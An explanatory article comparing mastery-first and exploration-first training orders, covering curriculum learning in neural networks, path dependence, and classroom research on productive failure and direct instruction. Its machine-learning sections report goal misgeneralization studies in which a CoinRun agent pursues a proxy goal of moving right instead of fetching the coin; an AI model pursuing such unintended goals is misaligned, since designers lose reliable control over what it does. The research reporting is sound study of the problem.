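# Training order and generalization: does learning by mastery first or exploration first change behavior in new situations?

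## What training order means and how its effects are measured

Training order is the sequence in which a learner, such as a pupil, a laboratory animal or a computer program, meets its lessons, examples or tasks. For example, a program might learn a simple video game in which a character runs through a level to fetch a coin. One trainer starts with levels where the coin is always at the far right end, and adds levels where the coin can be anywhere only once the program fetches it nearly every time. Another trainer uses the same levels in the same numbers, but in the reverse order. Both programs may end up equally good at the levels they practised, yet they may behave differently in a level unlike any of those. If they do, the difference could lie in their abilities or in the goals they learned.

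A curriculum is a planned sequence of training material, tasks or environments. In a mastery-first curriculum, the learner is taught a method, or practises narrow or easy tasks until it succeeds reliably, before it meets varied or unsolved ones. In an exploration-first curriculum, the learner tries varied or unsolved problems before anyone teaches it the method or trains it to maximise reward on a particular task.

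### Four choices behind two names

The two names are convenient, but they cover at least four separate choices.

| What varies | Mastery-first version | Exploration-first version |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Explanation, then problems | Problems, then explanation |
| Difficulty | Easy examples, then hard ones | Hard examples, then easy ones |
| Variety | Narrow environments, then varied ones | Varied environments, then narrow ones |
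| Source of the behavior | Imitation, then trial and error | Trial and error, then imitation |

The choice between teaching students before or after they attempt problems arises mostly in classrooms, where the two orders are called instruction-first and problem-solving-first. Research on "productive failure" favors letting students struggle before the lesson. Difficulty and variety matter for both people and machines. The choice between imitation and trial and error arises in building language models. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) describes how current AI systems typically go from learning on raw data to supervised fine-tuning, in which they imitate example answers, and then to reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the system so that its actions earn more reward.

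A trainer can set each of these choices separately, so a result on one does not settle another. For example, a program could begin with levels that are easy but very varied, making it mastery-first in difficulty and exploration-first in variety. Results on one kind of learner also do not necessarily carry over to another. Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2021), in *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks*, trace experiments on easy-first training back to a 1927 study of dogs learning a visual discrimination. Later work also found benefits in mice, rats, pigeons and humans. Standard neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting many internal weights, have mostly benefited only modestly or not at all.

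### New situations, and two ways to fail in them

Education researchers classify new problems by how different they are from those in the lesson. Near transfer means applying what was learned to problems with the same solution structure, while far transfer means applying it to problems that share only the underlying principle. A pupil who has learned to balance two children on a seesaw by multiplying weight by distance shows near transfer by balancing two different children, and far transfer by explaining why a longer spanner helps loosen a tight bolt.

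Machine learning researchers more often ask whether a situation is out-of-distribution, meaning that situations of its kind occurred rarely or never in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) distinguished two failures that can happen in such situations. In a capability failure, the agent (a program that acts in an environment) stops doing anything useful. Their conference slides include the example of an agent whose view of the game they corrupted by changing the contrast. In goal misgeneralization, an agent that behaved as intended in training keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend.

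Langosco and colleagues' main demonstration used CoinRun, a game much like the one described above. The agent starts on the left and must avoid enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10, for getting the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When they moved it to random reachable places, the agent still made its way skilfully to the right end and generally ignored the coin. It behaved as if its goal were to move right. This is a proxy goal, meaning one that calls for nearly the same behavior as the intended goal in training but different behavior elsewhere.

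The observations fit the hypothesis that the agent learned to move right, but they also fit others, such as that it was heading for the wall. To check, the researchers made the end wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. Two components of one trained system had therefore learned different proxies, which is a reason to be careful when talking about "the" goal of an agent.

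Scores also need to be compared with a baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a crude policy that picked at random among moving right, jumping right and moving down-right got it 55.50% of the time, just by running into it. They think the difference of 3.63 percentage points plausibly comes from the trained agent's skill at staying alive. They also saw the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

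More varied training largely fixed the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that agents improved greatly when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could handle coins placed anywhere. These experiments changed what the training contained but not its order. Testing order would require giving every agent the same number of scattered coins and varying only when they appeared.

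### Building a fair test

The ideal comparison changes only the order of training. Two learners receive the same material and the same amount of training, then attempt the same unfamiliar problems. Because no two pupils are identical, classroom researchers have to compare groups, ideally formed at random. They often report the result as an effect size, which is the difference between the groups' average scores in standard deviations.

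Networks allow a tighter design because an experimenter can copy one exactly. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) describes a procedure called branch-and-hold. The experimenter trains a network up to a chosen step, saves its complete state, and makes two copies. For a set stretch of training, one thing is changed in one copy while everything else is kept matched, including the random numbers. Both copies then train to the end, and the experimenter compares their predictions on a fixed set of inputs. The experimenter repeats the procedure with several random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's chance elements) and reports the average difference between the paired runs with its uncertainty. In a test of order, the only change is the order of the lessons, with one copy trained on lesson A then lesson B and the other on B then A.

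The complete training state includes the network's weights and, for most training algorithms, a running average of past updates. With a decay factor of 0.99, a common setting, an update takes about 69 steps to lose half its influence on this average. With a factor of 0.999, it takes about 693. If one branch keeps the average and the other resets it, any difference between them could come from the reset as well as from the training order.

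Even with matched material, three complications can pass for an effect of order or hide one.

Recency is the most obvious confound in comparing training orders, because reversing two lessons also changes which one the learner met last. In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025), each model received the same high-quality data in a different tenth of its training run. The models' final error on held-out text depended on the placement, and the best place was not always the very end. One remedy is to end both orders with an identical phase, long enough for the advantage of the latest lesson to fade.

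The strength of the recency effect depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. *Straight to Zero* (2025) reports that language models trained at a constant learning rate strongly overfitted to the end of their training data, whereas models whose rate fell to zero did not. Developers usually lower the rate during training, so the same example changes the network less if it comes late. In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* (2025), Luo, Sun and colleagues sorted training text from low to high quality. Sorting clearly beat random shuffling at a constant rate, but much of the advantage disappeared under the standard decreasing rate. When they lowered the rate more gently and averaged the last few saved versions of the model, sorting raised the average benchmark score by 1.64% over shuffling.

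*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) shows that the better training order can depend on the learning-rate schedule. Its main experiments took a 630-million-parameter language model already trained on 200 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text and trained it on about 21 billion more, a fixed share of them mathematical. The mathematics either came in one block at the end or started earlier, mixed with web text. When the learning rate fell throughout this period, the early mixture gave the lower final error on mathematical text. When the rate was constant and nothing else changed, the block at the end gave the lower error. This reversal held for three different amounts of mathematics and for a second type of model. Testing only one schedule would have suggested a general rule about order that the other schedule contradicts, so a fair test has to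 try each order under more than one schedule.

Unequal exposure is easier to miss. Many curricula start with a small set of easy examples and add harder ones, so the training set grows over time. In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) added a control in which the training set grew the same way but the examples came in random order. On standard benchmarks, random order did at least as well as easy-first and hard-first order, which suggests that any benefit came from the growing training set.

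In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained language models on either English or another corpus (code, mathematics, German or Finnish) for the first half of training, then mostly on English for the second half. Models that began with the other corpus ended with substantially higher error on English at all three sizes, from 100 million to 1 billion parameters. The experiment is useful evidence of how early training on another corpus can hurt later performance, but it does not separate the effect of order from that of exposure, because these models had also seen much less English in total.

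### When order can matter at all

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Each step computes the direction in which the loss falls fastest from wherever the network now stands, and moves a little way in it. Lesson B therefore pushes the network differently depending on whether lesson A has already moved it. For two small steps the gap can be written down. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients (slopes) of the two lessons' losses at the starting point, H₁ and H₂ the matrices that describe how those slopes change nearby, and η the learning rate. To a good approximation, the end point after lessons 1 and 2 differs from the end point after 2 and 1 by

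η²(H₂g₁ − H₁g₂).

For one pair of steps this is tiny. Whether such differences survive a whole training run depends on the shape of the loss.

If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) with a single minimum, and the last phase trains on all the material until nothing improves, the network ends at that minimum whatever order came before. Saglietti and colleagues analyse a variant in which a simple network trains on separate slices of the data, each to convergence. With a convex loss, the final slice alone determines where the network ends, "with no memory of the progress made at intermediate steps". Exchanging the slices would change the result, but only because a different slice would come last. Order can still affect how fast training converges on convex problems. Weinshall, Cohen and Amir (2018), in *Curriculum Learning by Transfer Learning*, proved for linear regression that convergence speed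 depends on the difficulty of the examples.

In deep networks, which stack many layers of adjustable weights, many settings of the weights can fit the training data equally well but give different outputs on other data, and the path training takes can affect which setting the network reaches. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example using strings of brackets. A network had to label each string valid or invalid, and two rules fitted the training strings equally well: the numbers of opening and closing brackets match, or the brackets nest properly. A string such as ")(" separates the rules because its counts match but its brackets don't nest properly. Li and colleagues trained 270 small Transformers (the type of network behind current language models), and every one reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in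 training. On strings that separate the rules, however, 66 followed the counting rule perfectly, 28 came close to the nesting rule, and 18 went by the first symbol.

Depth and weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small, had the most influence on which rule a network followed, but chance also played a large part. Changing only how the training examples were shuffled shifted accuracy on the separating strings by at least 10% in a plurality of cases, and by over 90% at the extreme. Changing the random starting weights had about as much effect. These differences would not show up in a test on familiar strings, so studying the effects of order requires tests outside the training distribution. Li and colleagues suspect that the first-symbol rule is left over from early training and that the network learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs.

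These were random shuffles, so they show that sequence can matter, but not that mastery-first or exploration-first training pushes behavior in a particular direction. Deliberate orders can have much larger effects, at least in special cases. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, trained networks on arithmetic that wraps around at 9,973, using 0.3% of the possible inputs. Two fixed orders reached 99.5% test accuracy after 487 and 659 passes through the data, while ordinary shuffling of the same examples reached 0.30% after 5,000. The successful network's internal representation mirrored the structure of the ordering, so the sequence supplied information that no single example contained. Most curricula don't encode such information in their order, so simply putting easy lessons first is unlikely to produce effects this large.

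### Path dependence

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, use the term "path dependence" for the degree to which a trained model's behavior depends on the details and order of its training. They care about it because of what it would imply for controlling a model's goals.

If path dependence is high, small changes in training can produce large changes in how the final model generalizes. Early features persist and shape later ones, so a developer could check a half-trained model for honesty, for example, and have some confidence that the result would still hold at the end of training. Early corrections would also have strong effects. However, two laboratories using roughly the same training procedure might get models that behave differently in new situations, and they might have to copy each other's procedures very exactly to avoid this.

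If path dependence is low, the data, architecture and training method largely determine the final result. Later training can erase structures that looked stable halfway through, and early tests and corrections then no longer hold. But models from different laboratories should be more alike, and a theorist could predict the final model from which solutions training favors overall, without tracing each step.

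How much training order matters probably varies across machine learning. The bracket networks were highly sensitive to their training histories. In small image-recognition experiments, Harwani and Zheng found that an early phase of random labels did lasting harm to small networks, but large enough networks reached nearly the same accuracy regardless of which data came first. Training order can also affect an agent's goals. Brown and Young trained agents in two stages, each with a different object to seek, and found that reversing the stages could significantly change the agents' final preferences if the objects shared a color or shape.

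## Attempting problems before being taught

The best-known form of problem-solving-first teaching is productive failure, a lesson design by the learning scientist Manu Kapur. Students first work on a hard problem without help and typically produce several flawed solutions. The teacher then compares these attempts, shows where each falls short, and uses them to build the standard solution. Kapur and Roll use "failure" in *Productive Failure* to mean only that students typically don't find the right solution by themselves before the teacher explains it.

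### A lesson on standard deviation

*Learning from productive failure* (Kapur, 2015) describes a 2012 experiment with 133 ninth-graders at a public school in Singapore. The topic was standard deviation, a measure of how widely numbers spread around their average. The students would normally have studied it a year later. The main problem gave the goals three football strikers scored in each of 20 seasons. Students had to devise a formula for consistency and say which striker was most consistent.

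Kapur and Roll print the full data. All three strikers average 14 goals a season, with a worst season of 9 and a best of 19, so neither the average nor the range separates them. A group might next try adding up the changes from one season to the next. If they keep the plus and minus signs, the rises and falls cancel, leaving only the difference between the first and last seasons. The total for the striker Mike Arwen is 0, which makes him look perfectly consistent, although his tally changed by four or five goals every year. Dropping the signs fixes that, but the total would then change if the same 20 numbers were put in a different order.

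Standard deviation avoids both problems. It takes each season's distance from the average, squares it so that nothing cancels, averages the squares and takes the square root:

SD = √( Σ(x − m)² / N )

Here x is the number of goals in a season, m is the striker's average and N is the number of seasons. The result is 2.4 for Dave Backhand, 2.6 for Arwen and 3.4 for Ivan Right, so Backhand is the most consistent. A student who has just seen rises and falls cancel out has a reason to care why the formula squares the differences.

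The same teacher taught both orders, over four periods of 50 minutes.

| Period | Problem-solving-first | Instruction-first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Groups of three tackle the striker problem without help | Teacher explains the concept through two worked examples, each followed by a similar problem |
| 2 | Groups continue | Students solve three more similar problems, and the teacher discusses them |
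| 3 | Teacher compares the groups' solutions, then works through the standard one | Groups of three solve the striker problem, and the teacher discusses it |
| 4 | Three practice problems, with discussion | The same three practice problems, with discussion |

The problem-solving-first groups came up with six solutions on average, and none found the standard formula. The instruction-first students applied the formula they had learned. The next day everyone took a test with three kinds of question. Some required students to calculate a standard deviation and interpret it in context. Others tested understanding, for example by having students repair a flawed measure of spread or explain why the formula has its form. The transfer questions concerned normalization, a way of putting scores from different scales on a common footing, which none of the students had studied. Both sets of students did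 about equally well on calculation, but the problem-solving-first students did significantly better on understanding and transfer.

It's hard to credit all of this to order. The instruction-first students solved five routine problems before they saw the strikers, while the others spent two periods on one rich problem. Only the problem-solving-first teaching was built around comparing students' flawed solutions, which is close to what students had to do on some of the understanding questions. This is less of a problem for the transfer questions. Kapur also compared existing classes instead of assigning individual students at random. This was a bigger weakness in the first of three experiments in *Classroom-based Experiments in Productive Failure* (Kapur and Bielaczyc, 2011), which had only two classes of ninth-graders, one of 39 and one of 35. With so few classes, one unusually keen class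 could produce a difference that looks like an effect of order.

Kapur answers that randomised experiments have found the same advantage. One that Kapur cites, published by Schwartz and colleagues in 2011, kept the material closer to constant. The researchers taught physics concepts such as density to 128 adolescents. One group learned the concepts and formulas and then practised on a set of cases. The other group had to invent formulas for the same cases and heard the explanation only afterwards. Both groups became equally good at using the formulas, but they differed in how well they grasped that density is a ratio of mass to volume. Schwartz's *Why Direct Instruction Earns a C- in Transfer* reports that the two groups remembered the surface details of the cases equally well, but the inventing group more often reproduced the ratio.

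### Why a failed attempt might help

Researchers usually offer three explanations for why attempting a problem first can help. The attempt makes students recall what they already know, such as averages, graphs and differences, and find out what each is good for. It also shows them what they can't yet do, so they know what to listen for when the teacher explains. Finally, comparing several solutions draws attention to the problem's deep structure, the features any correct solution has to handle, rather than to surface details such as whether the problem is about football.

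The main evidence for the first explanation is that students who generated more solutions learned more from the later lesson. But abler students may do better at both, so Kapur and Bielaczyc repeated the comparison in three schools with very different mathematics results, with 302 students in total. Students of high and low ability differed less in the number of solutions they generated than their exam results would suggest, and solving problems first worked better in all three schools. This makes ability a less likely explanation, though motivated students might still both try more ideas and pay more attention in the lesson.

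If the benefit of trying a problem first comes from the struggle itself, then helping students during their attempts should reduce it. Kapur tested this with 109 seventh-graders in three classes, again with only one class per condition. The class that tried the problem unaided did best, and the class that received hints and prompts while trying did not do significantly better than the instruction-first class. In a similar comparison, Katharina Loibl and Nikol Rummel found that guidance improved students' solutions but made no significant difference to what they learned in the end.

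*From problem-solving to sensemaking* (2021) pooled 118 comparisons between different ways of preparing students for a lesson. Guided attempts beat unaided ones by 0.08 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.20), so a teacher can apparently help while students attempt a problem without losing the benefit of attempting it first. It is less certain whether students need to attempt a problem at all. Unaided problem solving beat other preparatory activities by 0.22 standard deviations, but the interval ran from −0.06 to 0.51, so the true difference could be zero or substantial.

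### Preparation for future learning

Older research suggests why the benefit might depend on the explanation that follows. Schwartz and Bransford (1998), in *A Time for Telling*, argue that a lecture works well for people who already know the problem it solves. Football coaches can learn a great deal from a champion coach's talk because they have faced the situations it describes. Novices tend to memorise such a talk, and often think they have understood it when they haven't. For example, a novice can follow a sentence about a dressmaker cutting cloth with scissors without picturing, as an expert would, scissors with one large finger hole and a blade that rests flat on the table.

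Their remedy is to have students study contrasting cases, examples that differ in ways that matter. In their first experiment, undergraduates looked for patterns in data from classic memory studies for one set of concepts and only read summaries of the studies for another set. They then heard a lecture on both. When they judged general statements about the concepts, as in a conventional test, they scored near the maximum on both sets. But when they had to predict the results of a new experiment, they did well only on the concepts whose data they had analysed.

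A second experiment tested whether analysing the data helped only because it was more work. For one topic, 18 graduate students analysed cases and read a chapter, and for another they read and summarised a chapter. They reported spending about as long on each. Analysing the cases again led to more correct predictions. It even helped with concepts the students had failed to spot in the data. They used these in their predictions 44% of the time, against 11% for concepts they had left out of their summaries. In a third experiment, analysing the cases twice without a lecture led to worse predictions than analysing them and then hearing a lecture.

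These experiments mostly varied what students did before the explanation, so they don't directly compare attempting problems before a lecture with attempting them after. They do suggest that early exploration can help students learn more from an explanation, even if they haven't yet worked out the answer.

In 2004, Daniel Schwartz and Taylor Martin tested whether attempting a problem first prepares students to learn from later instruction. Ninth-graders studying statistics either tried to invent a way to compare scores from different distributions, or learned a method and practised it. Everyone then took a test with a difficult problem of this kind. Half of the test papers also included an earlier question with a worked example that students could apply to the difficult problem. The two groups did about equally well without the worked example, but when it was included, the students who had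 tried to invent a method did much better, while the others gained little. Trying to invent a method had left students better prepared to learn something new, and a test without the worked example would have missed this benefit.

Most classroom experiments measure what students can do on their own after the last lesson. They may understate the benefits of exploring first if those benefits appear only when students get another explanation or example.

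### What the pooled results show

Kapur and Roll summarise a 2021 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, by Kapur and Tanmay Sinha. It covers 53 studies with more than 12,000 participants and includes 166 comparisons between problem-solving followed by instruction and the reverse order. Students who solved problems first scored 0.36 standard deviations higher on conceptual knowledge and transfer, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.51. If scores follow a bell curve, the average problem-solving-first student would outscore about 64% of the instruction-first students. On procedural knowledge, which 51 of the comparisons measured, the difference was −0.03, or essentially zero.

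The average includes many studies in which the order made no detectable difference. An earlier review, *When Productive Failure Fails* (Sinha and Kapur, 2019), counted 60 comparisons between the two orders. Problem-solving-first did significantly better in 36, instruction-first in 7, and the other 17 showed no significant difference.

Age is one possible reason. For students in grades 2 to 5, the meta-analysis gives an average effect of −0.09, slightly in favor of instruction first. The interval printed beside it, −0.92 to −0.16, does not contain −0.09, so it probably describes the gap between these children and the older students. If so, young children benefit clearly less from problem-solving-first than older students do, but there's little evidence that it harms them. Younger children may lack relevant knowledge, or may not be good at checking their own solutions.

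Instruction first also did slightly better for domain-general skills, such as learning to change one variable at a time in an experiment. Students may not notice when their attempts at these skills fail. A child who changes three things at once and makes a toy car go faster seems to have succeeded, and has no reason to doubt the method. In the striker problem, by contrast, a student can see that a formula gives an absurd answer. If attempts help because students notice a gap, then problem-solving-first should work best where students can judge their own attempts, and Kapur and Roll advise teachers to choose such problems. They also advise against using the method in every lesson, and suggest saving it for three to five central concepts a semester.

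### How much of the effect is due to order?

Of the 166 comparisons, 81 were experiments that assigned students at random and varied only the order. The other 85 were quasi-experiments, which used whole classes and often changed other things, such as the teacher, the prompts or the style of explanation. The estimated advantage was larger in the quasi-experiments, but not significantly.

Sinha and Kapur respond to disappointing results mainly by arguing that many of these lessons weren't really productive failure. They scored each lesson on seven features, including whether students generated several solutions, worked in groups and had a teacher who built on their attempts. The more of these features a lesson had, the larger the advantage of problem-solving-first. On their fitted line, the advantage is about 0.65 standard deviations larger for a lesson with all the features than for one with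 none. Their 2019 count shows the same pattern. The teacher built on students' solutions in 64% of the comparisons that favored problem-solving-first, in 35% of those with no significant difference, and in none of the seven comparisons that favored instruction-first.

The reply is reasonable, since a teacher who ignores the students' attempts leaves out half of the design, but it makes it harder to say what order contributes. If the advantage depends on group work and lively discussion, some of it may come from those features and not from the order. The lessons with the most features also came mainly from the less controlled studies, with quasi-experiments including 77% of the features on average and randomised experiments 32%. Sinha and Kapur argue that strict experiments often weaken both lessons to make them comparable, and end up comparing two poor lessons that differ in one respect.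 That's a good argument for a school choosing between two complete ways of teaching, but it doesn't help much in finding out whether order alone matters.

Once students know the formula, the striker problem becomes an exercise in applying it. Reversing the lesson therefore changes both when students work on the problem and what they do with it, and no experimental design can fully separate the two.

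Sinha and Kapur's search method could also have biased the average. They started with 1,212 records of articles citing any of five papers by Kapur on productive failure, and 45 articles met their criteria. An experiment that compared the same two orders without citing any of those papers would have had little chance of being included. Such experiments could easily exist in related research traditions, such as cognitive load theory, which holds that unguided problem solving overloads a novice's working memory.

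Correcting for publication bias raised the meta-analysis's estimate from 0.36 to 0.87. Such corrections normally lower an average effect, because journals tend to favor striking results. One of the two checks tested for a shortage of small studies with weak results and found none. The 0.87 comes from the other, a p-curve analysis, which excludes results that aren't statistically significant and estimates how large an effect would typically produce p-values as small as those that remain. If the method works well in some lessons and not in others, this estimate mostly reflects the lessons where it worked.

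Sinha and Kapur defend the estimate by arguing that results varied only moderately between studies, but their own analysis found that the advantage depended on age and lesson design. The companion review gives another reason for doubt. Its correction for publication bias changed a difference of 0.08 in favor of guided attempts into one of 0.55 in favor of unaided attempts, yet the same review reported a 99% probability that the difference was smaller than 0.2. It's hard to see how both could be right. The uncorrected 0.36 is a much safer summary than 0.87, but it is still an average over lessons that often differed in more than order.

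Kapur and Roll also write that the effect in the most faithful lessons, up to 0.58, is about three times what a good teacher achieves in a year. This comparison seems too generous. In the standard-deviation experiment, the test came one day after the lesson and focused on the concept the lesson had taught. A year's progress on a broad examination is much harder to raise.

### Trying it with other students and topics

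To test whether missing features explain the weak results with young children, researchers restored those features in a study of 228 fifth-graders learning about equivalent fractions. In every condition, the teacher compared typical flawed solutions with the correct one. Some children worked in pairs and others alone. Problem-solving-first still had no significant advantage on the test of conceptual knowledge, and working in pairs did not help either. The test was not very reliable, and the study was designed to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed a small benefit. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that young children would benefit as much as teenagers if teachers followed the design more closely.

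Loibl and Rummel (2014), in *Knowing what you don't know makes failure productive*, found that students learning about variance (the square of the standard deviation) benefited both from trying to solve problems before instruction and from a teacher who built on typical student solutions. Loibl and Leuders (2025), in *Can failure be made productive also in Bayesian reasoning?*, tried the same design on Bayesian reasoning, which means updating a probability given new evidence. A typical problem asks how likely it is that someone who tests positive for a disease has it. Suppose 10 people in 1,000 are ill and 8 of them test positive, but so do 99 of the 990 healthy people. Then only 8 of the 107 people who test positive are ill, or about 7%.

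Loibl and Leuders divided 75 students among four conditions. Students attempted the problem either before or after the lesson, and the lesson either did or did not discuss typical student solutions. Neither factor had a significant effect. Loibl and Leuders suggest that the students recalled what they knew about probability but did not explore the problem or notice what they were missing. The solutions discussed in the lesson also did not match the ones students had produced, so the lesson could not correct their particular mistakes.

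Both explanations fit the proposed mechanisms well. Bayesian problems might be a poor choice for this kind of lesson because a wrong answer such as 80% seems sensible to the student who gives it. But the experiment was also small. If the true advantage were 0.36, a comparison between two groups of about 37 students would detect it only about one time in three, so the result is weak evidence against a benefit of that size. It is better evidence that having students try problems before the explanation does not automatically help. Teachers can easily arrange that order, but the attempt also has to show students something they need to know.

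## Teaching the method first

The main argument for explaining a method before students try to use it comes from cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s. Working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, can process only about four new items at once, and only briefly. Long-term memory has no known limit, but new knowledge has to pass through working memory to get there. A lesson that makes students keep too many new things in mind will therefore teach them little. Once something is in long-term memory, students can recall and use it without running into the limit on new items.

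A task demands more when a person has to consider more of its parts together. Sweller calls this element interactivity. Ashman, Kalyuga and Sweller (2019), in *Problem-solving or Explicit Instruction*, give the example of animals in a forest. A student can learn the animals' names one at a time, but to work out what happens to the hawks when the slugs die off, the student has to keep in mind both that thrushes eat slugs and that hawks eat thrushes. A student who already knows the food chain can answer without effort, so element interactivity depends on the student as well as the material.

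A student who attempts an unfamiliar problem has to search for a method while keeping track of the problem. Worked examples, which show every step of a solution, remove the search and leave more working memory for understanding the solution. They help less as students become more skilled. A student who already knows the method still has to compare each printed step with it, which takes effort and teaches nothing new. Solving problems then becomes the better exercise. Researchers call this the expertise reversal effect.

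From these two effects, the theory predicts that the explanation should come first when the material has many interacting parts and the students are novices. When the material has few parts, or the students already know most of them, they can manage the search for a solution, and attempting problems first may do no harm or may even help. Ashman and colleagues cite three studies that compared a worked example followed by a problem with the same pair in reverse order. In all three, students did better with the example first.

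Overload can explain why novices learn little from attempting a problem, but it's less clear why they should then learn less from an explanation given after they have stopped working on it. The attempt may only take up time they could have spent practising the method after learning it. These two causes are hard to separate, because students who get the explanation last often have no practice after it.

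### Mastery learning

In mastery learning, which the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom proposed in 1968, the teacher divides a course into short units and tests the class after each one. Students who score below a set mark, typically 80 or 90%, get more explanation and practice and then take another version of the test. They start the next unit only once they have reached the mark.

In 1990, Chen-Lin Kulik, James Kulik and Robert Bangert-Drowns pooled 108 controlled evaluations of mastery programs and found that the programs raised examination scores by about half a standard deviation. In a 1987 review of whole-class programs, Robert Slavin found moderate benefits on tests that researchers had written to match the lessons, but essentially none on standardized tests. Standardized tests cover more than one course's units, though they don't test transfer, so the evidence that mastery learning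 helps students beyond the taught material is weak.

These trials also provide little evidence about order. The students who had to reach a set mark often got extra teaching time and feedback, and teachers in the ordinary courses used for comparison generally explained methods before setting problems too.

### Does it matter how a child reached mastery?

Suppose a child wants to know whether a ball rolls farther from a steeper ramp. If one ramp is steep and smooth and the other is shallow and rough, the child can't tell which difference mattered. A sound experiment changes only the steepness.

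Klahr and Nigam (2004), in *The Equivalence of Learning Paths in Early Science Instruction*, studied how 112 third- and fourth-graders learned this principle. Every child first designed four experiments with ramps. A randomly chosen group then watched an experimenter set up good and bad experiments, judged whether each would let them "tell for sure", and heard why it would or wouldn't. The others kept designing their own experiments without explanations or feedback. All the children then designed four more experiments.

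Eight children had designed four sound experiments at the start. Among the other 104, the average number of sound experiments rose from 1.0 to 3.1 for the taught children and from 0.6 to 1.5 for those who had to discover the principle themselves. Klahr and Nigam counted a child as a master if at least three of the child's last four experiments were sound. Of the 52 taught children, 40 (77%) met this standard, compared with 12 of the 52 others (23%).

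About a week later, the children criticised two science-fair posters by older pupils, one of them about whether boys or girls have better memories. Children who had mastered the method by being taught made 12.5 valid criticisms on average, and those who had mastered it by discovery made 13.8, a difference that was not significant. Children who hadn't mastered it averaged 8 or 9 in both groups. Klahr and Nigam concluded that what children learn matters more than how they learn it.

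That conclusion relies on comparing two groups that were not formed at random. The 12 children who mastered the method by discovery were probably among the ablest in their group, whereas the 40 who mastered it after being taught made up most of theirs. It's safer to compare all the children who were taught with all those who weren't. Averaging the published scores for these full groups gives about 11.5 criticisms for the taught children and 10.2 for the others, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Teaching had a large effect on the ramp experiments but at most a modest one on the poster critiques.

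The experiment also compared instruction with no instruction, since nobody explained the principle to the discovery group. *Direct instruction vs. discovery* (Dean and Kuhn, 2007), a much longer follow-up, made the same comparison. One group of 15 fourth-graders worked on problems that required controlling variables in 12 sessions over 10 weeks. A second group of 15 did the same after a session of direct instruction, and a third had only the instruction. Dean and Kuhn concluded that direct instruction was neither necessary nor sufficient for lasting mastery. This is a good reason not to judge a method by a test on the same day, although groups of 15 are too small to rule out a useful head start from instruction.

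Matlen and Klahr (2012), in *Sequential effects of high and low instructional guidance*, did vary the order. They gave 57 third-graders two training sessions about a week apart. In a high-guidance session, the experimenter explained why experiments were sound or unsound. In a low-guidance session, the child designed experiments and answered questions but got no explanation. Each of four groups received one of the four possible sequences, and 52 children stayed to the end. The last column below gives the percentage who designed at least three sound ramp experiments out of four on a test five months later.

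| First session | Second session | Children | Succeeded after five months |
|---|---|---|---|
| High guidance | High guidance | 14 | 100% |
| High guidance | Low guidance | 11 | 91% |
| Low guidance | High guidance | 14 | 86% |
| Low guidance | Low guidance | 13 | 54% |

Children who got the explanation first were ahead after one session, but the others caught up once they got it too. Matlen and Klahr found no significant difference between the two mixed orders on any later test of learning or transfer. With groups of 11 and 14, they could have reliably detected only a difference of more than one standard deviation, so a moderate advantage for either order is still possible.

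Matlen and Klahr think low guidance failed to prepare the children because a ball rolls down the ramp whether or not the experiment is sound, so they got no feedback when they were wrong. Productive failure also seems to depend on learners getting that feedback.

### Two experiments on light bulbs

Ashman and colleagues tested training order on more complicated material. Pupils aged about 10 at a school in Victoria, Australia, had to find the most efficient light bulb from figures like those below. They saw how much electricity each bulb used and how much light it produced, but not the last column.

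| Bulb | Electricity in (joules a second) | Light out (joules a second) | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| B | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| C | 30 | 12 | 40% |

Pupils often pick A because it gives out the most light. The right method is to divide the light by the electricity for each option and compare the percentages, which shows that B is best. Ashman and colleagues counted eight interacting elements in this procedure, about twice as many as working memory can handle when all of them are new.

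The first experiment randomly divided 64 pupils between the two orders. The problem-solving-first group spent 15 minutes on a booklet of problems while the instruction-first group read about an unrelated topic. Everyone then attended the same 25-minute lesson, which also explained why the common mistake was wrong. Afterwards the groups swapped tasks for another 15 minutes. Six days later, the instruction-first pupils scored 24.7 out of 35 on similar problems, against 17.6 for the problem-solving-first pupils. On transfer problems they scored 11.4 out of 28, against 8.3, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

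In the second experiment, with 71 other pupils, the tables listed the heat from each bulb instead of the light. Pupils had to subtract the heat from the electricity before they could divide, which raised the number of elements to twelve. Pupils who received instruction first now scored significantly higher on both kinds of problem, with 31.1 against 21.4 out of 48 on similar problems and 15.2 against 10.2 out of 27 on transfer problems.

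The effect sizes hardly changed between the two experiments, which weakens the apparent support for the idea that instruction first matters more as material gets more complex. They were 0.56 and 0.57 standard deviations for similar problems, and 0.47 and 0.56 for transfer. The transfer effect became statistically significant in the second experiment but was only slightly larger. Pupils in the second experiment also took the test after one day instead of six, so complexity wasn't the only difference. Neither experiment included simple material, for which the theory allows the opposite result.

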